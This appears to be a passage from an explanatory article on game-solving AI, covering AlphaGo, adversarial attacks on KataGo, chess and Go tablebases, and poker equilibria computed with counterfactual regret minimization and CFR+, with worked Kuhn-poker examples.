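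The policy network let the search concentrate on a few likely moves out of 250. The value network supplied the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write by hand. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout from the same position. Against its first professional opponent, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

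AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full board without a handicap, but Fan was well below the world's best. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

These matches were also short. An equal player would have nearly a one-in-five chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a one-in-eight chance of winning three out of three. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, still considers 2017 a reasonable date for superhuman play, because a version that DeepMind announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. That corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points. Even if Ke Jie had been 300 points stronger than AlphaGo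 in May and lost through bad luck, the October version would have overtaken him.

This argument holds only if a program's results against its own predecessor carry over to humans, which isn't guaranteed. Better evidence for the same date comes from fast online games around New Year 2017, in which AlphaGo, playing as Master, won 60 games against leading professionals and lost none. A player who wins 95 percent of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of winning 60 in a row.

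The October version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, starting from the rules and random play. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the search no longer used playouts. The training worked because a tree search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. After each batch of self-play games, the training program adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then made the next searches better. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

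DeepMind then used the same method for chess in AlphaZero, which reached a rating just below 3500. Stockfish, for years the leading chess program, now combines parts of both approaches. It still searches with alpha-beta, but since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a small neural network.

### Superhuman programs can still lose

A program can beat a superhuman Go program without being good at Go itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to defeat KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It eventually won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although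 amateurs can easily beat the adversary.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. More searching does not solve the problem. The attack has succeeded even when KataGo used ten million *visits* (a measure of search) per move, though a few dozen are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the technique and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

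In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against the trick, which is easy to explain to a novice. The first, which KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three resulting programs.

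| Program under attack | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, hand-written positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defenses almost completely stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against and made new ones harder to find. One new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But changes to the ring that a human would hardly notice were enough to defeat KataGo again. The adversary behind the 42 percent figure took about a quarter as much computing to train as its opponent.

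The researchers also found one attack of a different kind, which gets KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The adversaries that beat the nine-round version and the transformer still rely on rings, as Wu pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments.

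The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never reach a position that exposes its mistake. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. The network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) does this, and it judged ring positions from the adversary's games more accurately. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, but judging by the first transformer's losses, that alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. Nobody seems to have published a defense that holds up against newly trained adversaries.

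KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, but these results show that players cannot always be ranked on a single scale of strength. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's lead over humans in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, lost the first game in Seoul but won the match 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (2026), had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

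The same newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points. The Chinese-language article *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beat AI* (Guancha, 2026; title translated) put Shin's chance of winning the last game at 99 percent before the first move. But such estimates assume that both sides will play like a top program, and observers had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin. He deliberately avoided complicated fights and won by 4½ and 11½ points. KataGo therefore made up about 13 points in one loss and about six in the other, so Shin would probably have lost both games without the handicap.

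### How far anyone has solved chess and Go

A program that follows a weak solution has no such weaknesses, but neither game is close to having one.

Chess researchers have used retrograde analysis, as in checkers, to build *endgame tables* that give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free seven-piece set, by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. In one seven-piece position, checkmate takes 549 moves with best play.

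There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables, which Marc Bourzutschky computed and Lichess put online after work in 2025. The tables cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, so the computation can avoid most other eight-piece endings. The set contains only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in games, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives.

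The complete set of eight-piece tables is much further off. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can compute them on a powerful home computer. He had computed tables for two of the 2,520 combinations of pieces, both very unlikely to occur in a game. He estimated that the complete set would need 1.5 to 2 million gigabytes, and saw storage as the main obstacle.

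Even the full eight-piece set would leave most of the game unsolved. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 positions, so under the square root rule a proof would have to examine about 2 × 10^22. The proofs for checkers and Othello needed several thousand times more positions than the rule predicts. As a rough guide, if the same were true of chess, a proof would have to examine at least 10^26 positions, tens of millions of times as many as Othello took. Researchers have weakly solved some easier relatives of chess. A version on a 5×5 board is a draw, and White can force a win in losing chess, in which players try to get rid of their pieces and, as in checkers, must capture when they can.

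Researchers have solved Go only on very small boards. Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, of Maastricht University, solved the 5×5 board in the early 2000s with alpha-beta search, the method that had failed on the full-size board. Black, who moves first, wins all 25 points. The 6×6 board has only 11 more points, but each can be empty, black or white, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^11, or about 177,000. Müller still listed solving the 6×6 board as a goal in 2024.

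KataGo's developers publish large collections of analyzed openings for the 9×9 board, which is popular with beginners. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines that had looked like draws still looked like draws after much more analysis, while the estimates for some weaker moves changed considerably. The draws are probably correct, but they depend on KataGo's estimates of positions that nobody has searched to the end.

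## Why hidden cards make a game harder to compute

Limit hold 'em has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). Checkers has about 1,600 times as many, yet researchers solved it eight years earlier. One reason is that the Alberta group took up checkers in 1989, while serious work on limit hold 'em began only around 2003. Another is that hidden cards rule out the methods that worked for checkers.

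In limit hold 'em, each player has two private cards. The first round of betting comes before any shared cards. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting each time. A player may fold, call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by a fixed amount, up to four bets in a round. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

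### Information sets, equilibrium and exploitability

An *information set*, or decision point, consists of all the game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. Once all five shared cards are on the table, a player sees seven cards, and the opponent may hold any of 990 pairs from the other 45. The player has to act the same way in all 990 cases. Limit hold 'em therefore has far fewer information sets (about 3.19 × 10^14) than states.

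A *pure strategy* is a complete plan, with one action for every information set. A *mixed strategy* chooses among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. A player who remembers the whole game can get the same effect by choosing an action at random at each information set, as poker programs do.

In chess there is always a best move, and a player can make it every time. When information is hidden, predictable play gives it away. If Ann always lays the covered coin heads up, Ben learns to call heads. Koller and Pfeffer note in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that programs are especially vulnerable, because an opponent may be able to read the code or work out the strategy by testing the program repeatedly.

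A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that value on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. Finding an equilibrium therefore weakly solves the game.

*Exploitability* is how much less than the game's value a strategy earns, on average, against the opponent best suited to beat it. The covered coin game was worth −1/3 of a dollar to Ann. If she always plays heads, she can lose a dollar each time, so that strategy has an exploitability of 2/3 of a dollar. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

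### Three-card poker

Harold Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* works out every equilibrium of a tiny poker game. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players, Ann and Ben, each put one chip in the pot and draw a card. Ann either bets one more chip or passes. If she bets, Ben can call or fold. If she passes, Ben can pass too, or bet, in which case Ann can call or fold. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

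There are six possible deals and five ways the betting can go. Each player has six information sets, and most of the decisions are easy. Nobody should fold a 3 or call with a 1. A player with a 2 has no reason to bet first, because an opponent with a 1 will fold and an opponent with a 3 will call. The equilibrium frequencies for the remaining cases are as follows.

| Decision | How often |
|---|---|
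| Ann bets with a 3 | Any fraction *g*, from never to always |
| Ann bets with a 1, as a bluff | *g*/3 |
| Ann calls with a 2 after passing | *g*/3 + 1/3 |
| Ben bets with a 1 after Ann passes, as a bluff | 1/3 |
| Ben calls with a 2 | 1/3 |

Suppose Ann always bets with a 3 and bluffs with a 1 one time in three. When Ben has a 2 and faces a bet, Ann has a 3 three times out of four. If he calls, he loses two chips those three times and wins two the fourth time, an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the two choices are equally good for him. If Ann bluffed more often, he should always call, and if she bluffed less often, he should always fold.

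Ben's calls have a similar effect on Ann. If she passes with a 1, she loses one chip. If she bluffs, Ben has a 3 half the time and she loses two chips. The other half of the time he has a 2, and she breaks even on average because he folds two times in three and calls otherwise. So bluffing also loses her one chip on average.

With these strategies Ann loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game. Kuhn thought this was probably because she has to act first. The next table gives her average result for each deal, first when both play the equilibrium with *g* = 1, and then when she never bluffs and Ben responds by always folding a 2 to a bet.

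| Ann's card | Ben's card | Both play the equilibrium | Ann never bluffs, Ben folds every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | −4/3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | +4/3 | +1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | −1/9 |

Giving up bluffs doubles Ann's loss. She saves 1/3 of a chip when Ben has a 3 and would have called her bluff, but loses as much when he has a 2 and would often have folded. Those amounts cancel out, so the extra loss comes from the hands where she holds a 3, because Ben no longer calls her bets.

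Ben has to change his play to collect this. If he keeps calling with a 2 one time in three, Ann still loses only 1/18 of a chip when she doesn't bluff. An equilibrium strategy protects a player and gains from plain blunders, such as calling with a 1, but it does not punish every mistake. Ann can also avoid bluffing without losing more if she always passes at first, even with a 3, because Ben then never faces a bet that he could safely fold to.

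The right amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that if the bet is twice the opening chip, neither player should bluff, and the game is even.

### Why positions have no value of their own

In checkers, the value of a position depends only on what can happen next, so a program can work it out once and store it. A program can't do this for Ben's position when he has a 2 and Ann bets. If Ann bets only with a 3, he loses two chips by calling. If she also bets every time she has a 1, he breaks even on average by calling. His best action therefore depends on how Ann would play both the 1 and the 3, though she holds only one of them.

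When cards are hidden, the value of a decision depends on what the players do next and on how they have acted and would have acted in other circumstances. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) explain this in their account of the superhuman Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ann's best bluffing frequency, for example, depends on how often Ben calls, which depends on how often she bluffs. A program therefore cannot start at the end of the game and work out these frequencies one at a time.

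Solving each situation separately can fail even when each answer looks right. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example in which Ann secretly chooses heads or tails, and a public random draw then decides whether Ben must match her choice or name the opposite. Always saying heads is an equilibrium strategy for Ben, because he wins half the time whatever Ann does. Always saying tails is just as good. But if he combines the two solutions, saying heads when he must match and tails when he must name the opposite, Ann can beat him every time by choosing tails.

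Hidden cards also affect what it means to solve a game. Bowling and colleagues point out that "strongly solved" is not well defined for poker, because a position after the start has no unique value.

The checkers proof avoided most of the work by choosing one good move for a player and ignoring the alternatives. Poker allows less of this. A solution has to cover every deal, since nobody chooses the cards, and it has to include more than one action wherever a player chooses among actions at random. Limit hold 'em still has only 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after merging those that are equivalent by symmetry, fewer than the roughly 10^14 positions examined by the forward search in checkers. But once a program has proved that a checkers position is a draw, the result is final, whereas in poker a change in the probabilities at one information set can change the best action at many others, so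 programs have to keep revising the probabilities.

### From strategy tables to the sequence form

The oldest general method makes a table with a row for each of Ann's pure strategies, a column for each of Ben's, and the average payoff in each cell. *Linear programming*, a standard way of maximizing a linear formula under linear constraints, can then find the equilibrium probabilities. For Kuhn's game, the table has 27 rows and 64 columns. Kuhn cut it to eight rows and four columns by leaving out strategies that make no sense in poker, such as folding a 3.

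The table grows much faster than the game tree. Koller and Pfeffer considered the same game with *n* cards, which gives 3^*n* rows and 4^*n* columns. With ten cards, the tree has only 811 nodes, but the table has 62 billion cells. Leduc hold 'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, is already too large to write as a table. It has 288 information sets, and with just two possible actions at each, there would be 2^288 pure strategies, about 5 × 10^86.

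Most of this table is repetition, because two strategies that differ at a single information set still get separate rows. The *sequence form* avoids the repetition by listing sequences of a player's own actions instead of complete plans. Each sequence has a weight equal to the product of its actions' probabilities.

Suppose that with a certain card Ann passes 80 percent of the time and calls half of the bets that follow. The weight of "pass" is 0.8, and "pass, then call" and "pass, then fold" each have a weight of 0.4. The weights of "bet" and "pass" must add up to 1, and those of the two continuations of "pass" must add up to 0.8. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the probability that Ann calls a bet after passing.

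Using weights as the unknowns keeps the problem linear. If the unknowns were the probabilities of single actions, the payoff formula would multiply Ann's unknowns by each other. With weights, every term contains just one of Ann's unknowns and one of Ben's, a form that linear programming can handle. In the ten-card game each player has 41 sequences, so the table shrinks from 62 billion cells to 1,681.

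Romanovskii published the idea in 1962. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s and showed that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. Koller and Pfeffer built the method into Gala, a system that generates a game tree from a description of the rules. In an eight-card version of Kuhn's game, Gala's solution has the first player bet often with the lowest card, a little less often with the next, never with the middle cards and often again with the high ones. The bets with the lowest cards are bluffs, which Gala calculated without any knowledge of human psychology.

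Polynomial growth was still too fast for real poker. By 1997 Koller and Pfeffer had solved poker games with up to 140,000 nodes, but they doubted that anyone would ever solve the full-scale game. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold 'em, another game invented for research, with 3.94 million information sets after merging equivalent ones. Limit hold 'em has 3.5 million times as many. Efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of this number, so limit hold 'em would have needed about ten trillion times as much. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method that later solved it, needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets.

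### Abstraction and the programs of 2003

Koller and Pfeffer noticed that in small poker games a good player often treats different hands alike. They suggested *abstraction*, which means merging similar hands or bets to make a smaller game and solving that instead. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues did this for limit hold 'em, replacing a game of about 10^18 states with models of about 10^7 each.

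Most of the reduction came from sorting hands into six or seven groups, called buckets. All but one grouped hands by their chance of winning. The last held weak hands that could become very strong, such as four cards of one suit, and the solution used many of these for bluffs. The models replaced actual cards with the probabilities of moving from one pair of buckets to another when a new shared card appeared.

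The researchers also simplified the betting. Allowing three bets in a round instead of four made little difference, while allowing only two changed the strategy radically. Even with these simplifications, each model could cover only three of the four betting rounds, so the researchers had to join several models together. PsOpti1, the most successful program, used a separate solution for the first round. Its models for the later rounds ignored what the first round of betting had revealed and assumed that each player was equally likely to hold any hand. The researchers knew this was wrong, but the program still played surprisingly well.

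Before PsOpti1 and the other new programs, any competent human could easily beat the best programs at two-player hold 'em. PsOpti1 won 57 mbb/g overall against human opponents across 46,479 games. One mbb/g is a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) per game. One experienced player who lost a 1,000-game match to one of the new programs concluded that it had figured him out, although none of them adapted to their opponents.

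Gautam Rao, one of the world's best players at tables of five or fewer, played 7,030 games against PsOpti1 and won 48 mbb/g. The result of a single game typically varies by about six big blinds, so luck alone could easily shift the average over that many games by 70 mbb/g, and the match does not show that Rao was better. He did badly at first with his usual aggressive style because the program kept calling with weak hands that a human would fold. He then bet less aggressively and methodically tested the program for weaknesses, knowing that it would not adapt. Billings and colleagues thought an expert who understood the design could eventually win 200 mbb/g or more.

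### What abstraction costs

In Kuhn's game, merging hands can hurt a player. Suppose Ben has to treat a 1 and a 2 alike when he faces a bet. He still can't do better than calling one time in three, which keeps Ann from bluffing too much, but now he also calls that often with a 1, which can never win. When Ann has a 3 and Ben has a 1, she wins an extra 1/3 of a chip on average. This deal comes up one time in six, so merging the hands costs Ben 1/18 of a chip per game, his whole advantage.

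The solution to an abstract game protects a player only against opponents who ignore the same distinctions, but a real opponent can see them all. A more detailed abstraction usually produces a stronger program, but Schmid notes that it can also produce a more exploitable one, even if it only adds distinctions to the coarser version. The added detail may lead the program to rely more on distinctions that the opponent in the abstract game still cannot make.

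Merging bets causes worse problems in no-limit hold 'em. A program built to handle only bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips must treat a bet of 12,000 as one of them, so it misjudges the cost of a call. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested three strong no-limit programs from 2014 and 2016 against a simple opponent that looks two actions ahead. Schmid reports that the programs lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/g in their worst tests, while a player who folds every hand loses 750.

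For years nobody could measure a limit hold 'em strategy's exploitability exactly, because that requires computing the best possible reply to the strategy, which normally means going through the whole game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presented a much faster method. Until then, researchers had to judge their programs mainly by matches, which a program could win while remaining highly exploitable.

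## How counterfactual regret minimization works

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) computes near-perfect strategies through self-play, without using human games. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and tested it on limit hold 'em. For every action at every information set, the program keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there. It goes through the game many times, updating the totals on each pass and playing actions with high totals more often. The average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

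### Regret matching

The running total for an action is the player's total *regret*, *R*. After each round, the program updates it for every action *a*:

new *R*(*a*) = old *R*(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*b*) *v*(*b*)

Here *v*(*a*) is what the action would have earned in that round, and *p*(*b*) is the probability with which the player chose action *b*. The sum covers all the actions, so it equals the player's average earnings. *Regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, then sets the probabilities for the next round in proportion to the positive totals:

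*p*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

*R*⁺ is the total regret if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

Ann and Ben can learn the covered coin game this way. Both start by choosing heads half the time. In round 1, Ann would break even on average if she always chose heads. If she always chose tails, she would win one dollar half the time and lose three the other half, for an average loss of one dollar. Her equal mix of the two loses 50 cents on average, so her regret is +0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails.

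| Round | Ann plays heads | Ben calls heads | Ann's total regret for heads | Ann's total regret for tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 7 | 20% | 100% | −1.1 | +2.4 |

In round 2 Ann plays only heads and Ben calls only tails. Heads wins her one dollar and tails would have lost her three, so the total for tails falls by four. Ben soon learns to call heads, but Ann keeps playing heads and losing until the total for tails climbs back above zero.

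Neither player's current strategy settles down, but their average strategies are already reasonable. Over the seven rounds, Ann has played heads 81 percent of the time and Ben has called heads 75 percent, while the equilibrium is two-thirds for both. Ann's average strategy has an exploitability of 0.30 dollars and Ben's has 0.33.

### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

The method relies on a theorem about two-player zero-sum games. If both players' average regret per round is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

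The proof adds the two players' regrets. Ann's regret is what her best fixed choice would have earned against Ben's calls, minus what she actually earned. That choice would earn the same amount per round against Ben's average strategy. Ben's regret is calculated the same way. Ben lost whatever Ann earned, so their actual earnings cancel, and the regrets add up to the sum of the two exploitabilities per round. In the coin game, Ann's largest regret total after seven rounds is 2.4 and Ben's is 2.0. Together they come to 4.4, or 0.63 per round, which is the sum of the exploitabilities, 0.30 and 0.33.

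Regret matching guarantees that average regret falls toward zero, whatever the opponent does. If there are *A* actions and the values of any two never differ by more than *L*, no action's total regret can exceed *L*√(*AT*) after *T* rounds, so average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. The proof bounds the sum of the squares of the positive totals. Because the player chooses actions in proportion to these totals, most of the change in that sum cancels out, and it grows by at most *AL*² per round. After *T* rounds the sum is therefore at most *AL*²*T*, and no total can exceed its square root.

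### Counterfactual values

CFR applies regret matching separately at each information set, using a special measure of what each action is worth there. Even Leduc hold 'em has far too many complete plans, each covering all of a player's decisions, to apply regret matching to them directly.

The *counterfactual value* of action *a* at information set *I* is

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ *q*(*h*) × *u*(*h*, *a*)

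The sum covers every state *h* in the information set. *q*(*h*) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that state, assuming the player always acts to reach it. *u*(*h*, *a*) is the player's average payoff from choosing *a* in that state if both players then follow their current strategies.

*q* leaves out the player's own choices so that she can still learn how to play decisions she currently never reaches. Suppose Ann currently never passes with a 2 in Kuhn's three-card game. If the program included her probability of passing in *q*, her decision after passing would have a weight of zero and she could never learn how to play it.

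Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all their information sets. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately, even though the decisions affect each other.

### One pass through Kuhn's game

Kuhn's game has 30 endings and 24 states in which a player must act, two in each of its 12 information sets. For each action at each information set, the program stores a regret total and a strategy total, all starting at zero. Each pass has five steps.

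1. Use regret matching to compute the current probabilities at every information set. On the first pass they are all 50–50.
2. Follow every line of play from each deal. For each state, keep the probability that Ann's choices lead there and the probability that Ben's do.
3. Take the payoff at each ending and work back up the tree. The value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by their current probabilities.
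4. For each action in each state, subtract the value of the state from the value of the action, from the point of view of the player who is choosing. Multiply the difference by 1/6 (the probability of the deal) and by the probability that the opponent's choices lead to the state. Add the result to the action's regret total.
5. At each information set, multiply each action's current probability by the probability that the player's own choices lead there, and add the result to the action's strategy total.

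After the last pass, the program computes the average strategy by dividing each strategy total by the sum of the totals at its information set.

For example, Ann must decide whether to bluff when she holds a 1. If she bets in the first iteration, she wins one chip half the time, when Ben folds, and otherwise loses two, for an average loss of half a chip. If she passes, she loses 1¼ chips on average, partly because she calls half of Ben's bets. Ben may hold a 2 or a 3, and each deal has a probability of 1/6, so multiplying these averages by 1/3 gives counterfactual values of −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for passing.

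| Pass | How often Ann bets with a 1 | Value of betting | Value of passing | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/6 | −5/12 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | +1/8 | +5/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/12 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | | | | |

On the second pass Ann always bluffs, but Ben has learned to call with a 2 or a 3, so she always loses two chips. If she passed, she would lose only one, because she has learned to fold the 1 to a bet. She bluffs less on the third pass and not at all on the fourth. Her average bluffing rate over the four passes is 47 percent. After many more passes, the average falls into the equilibrium range of zero to one-third.

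Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013) includes a complete Java program for Kuhn poker that deals one random pair of cards per iteration instead of going through all six possible deals. They warn that the most common misunderstanding of CFR is to expect the final strategy to converge, when only the average strategy across iterations does.

The average also has to account for how often the player reaches each decision. Suppose that in one iteration Ann always passes with a 2 and calls every bet that follows. In another, she passes only 10 percent of the time and never calls. Her average calling frequency is then 1/1.1, or 91 percent, because she reached the decision whether to call ten times as often with the first strategy.

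### How many passes it takes, and how much memory

CFR's bound on a player's average regret for the whole game is

*D* × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where *D* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, *N* is the number of the player's information sets, *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them, and *T* is the number of passes. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many passes.

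In Kuhn's game, *D* is 4, *N* is 6 and *A* is 2. The formula requires about 11.5 million passes to guarantee an average exploitability of at most 0.01 chips. CFR does much better in practice. After 1,000 passes, the formula guarantees only that the average exploitability is at most 1.07 chips, but Li and Huang (2026) measured 0.013 in *GPU-CFR*.

Memory grows only linearly because the program stores just two numbers for each action at each information set, or 48 numbers for Kuhn's game. It recalculates everything else on each pass, including the probabilities of reaching each state, and it can generate the game tree from the rules. It needs no table relating every information set to every other. This helps greatly in poker, where one information set can contain hundreds of states. The largest abstraction that Zinkevich and colleagues solved had 1.65 × 10^12 states, a hundred times more than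 earlier methods had handled, but only 57 million information sets.

They also saved time by sampling one deal on each pass, represented as a sequence of buckets for each player, so a pass covered only 18,496 states. After 200 million passes, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet its strategy's exploitability was already below 13 mbb/g. After 2 billion passes, which took less than 14 days on four processors, exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g. For abstractions of different sizes, the number of passes needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, although the formula allows it to grow with the square of that number.

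Those exploitability figures apply only within the abstraction, but matches in the full game gave some independent evidence. The strategy from the largest abstraction beat the one from the smallest by 20 mbb/g, and another of the new programs beat all four competitors from the bankroll event of the 2006 computer poker competition.

### The changes in CFR+

In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, Tammelin (2014) made three changes to this procedure. CFR+ also goes through the whole tree on every pass, while many versions of CFR sample parts of it.

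The most important change in CFR+ is that it replaces any negative total regret with zero after each update. Suppose an action has a total of −10 under CFR and begins to gain 3 per pass. Its total goes to −7, −4, −1 and then +2, so the player needs four passes before choosing it again. Under CFR+, the total would already be zero, so it would rise to 3 after one pass and the player could choose the action on the next. With this change alone, Ann would return to tails in round 4 of the coin game instead of round 7.

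In CFR+, the players also update in turn. Ann updates first, and Ben then calculates his regrets against her new strategy. In the original CFR, both calculate their regrets from the same pair of strategies.

The third change gives later passes more weight in the average. Pass 1 counts once, pass 2 twice, and so on. After 100 passes, the last 50 supply three-quarters of the average instead of half, so the poor early strategies matter less. Tammelin also let the program leave out a chosen number of early passes.

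*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) compared CFR and CFR+ on several games. In a coin game much like Ann and Ben's, CFR needed 3,539 passes to reach an exploitability of 0.001, while CFR+ needed 343. On random games with 1,000 strategies for each player, CFR needed 510 passes and CFR+ needed 83. The gap was larger at an exploitability of 0.0001, which CFR+ reached in 331 passes and CFR had not reached after 10,000. In Rhode Island hold 'em, stopping regrets at zero helped, and giving later passes more weight helped further. Adding the weights to ordinary CFR made it worse.

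### What researchers proved and what they only observed

Tammelin and colleagues proved in 2015 that keeping regrets from falling below zero preserves the bound of *L*√(*AT*), and that the weighted average strategy converges to an equilibrium. But the bound for CFR+ in a whole game is twice the bound for CFR, so the theory does not explain why CFR+ is so much faster.

They did prove a result that offers a partial explanation. They compared a player with a rival who knows the future and may switch actions a few times during the run. If the rival switches even once, a player who uses regret matching can fall behind by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, because a large negative total takes so long to return to zero. With the CFR+ rule, the player's loss relative to the rival still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. This fits the example of the action at −10,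 but it does not show that such switches are common in poker.

The convergence proof also had a gap. It relied on the theorem that low regret gives an equilibrium, which assumes that both players update at the same time. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm noticed this and found a counterexample, which *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) restates. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and the first wins a point from the second only if both choose 1. Both alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. If they calculate their regrets in turn, the second player always compares actions against the first player's next choice. Neither ever has positive regret, yet their average strategies are 50–50, which is not an equilibrium. An opponent who always chooses 1 wins half a point per game from the second player's average strategy, while the second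 player would lose nothing by always choosing 0.

Burch and colleagues repaired the proof and recovered the original bound. In the counterexample, the first player keeps switching from 1 to 0 while the opponent is still playing 1, which makes the result worse. They proved that this never happens with regret matching, where a player's new strategy is always at least as good as the old one against the opponent strategy used to calculate the regrets.

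Nobody had proved that the current strategy of CFR+ converges, but it often does in practice. In Rhode Island hold 'em, it approached an equilibrium faster than CFR's average strategy did. In the 68-day limit hold 'em computation, the current strategy's exploitability fell faster than the average strategy's, so the team used the current strategy as the solution. Tammelin had found in 2014 that the current strategy converged slowly in one-card poker with small decks, which suggests that the hold 'em result depended on the game.

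Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy directly. That calculation does not depend on how they found the strategy, so neither the lack of a theorem nor the gap in the 2015 convergence proof weakened the hold 'em result.

### Discounted and predictive variants

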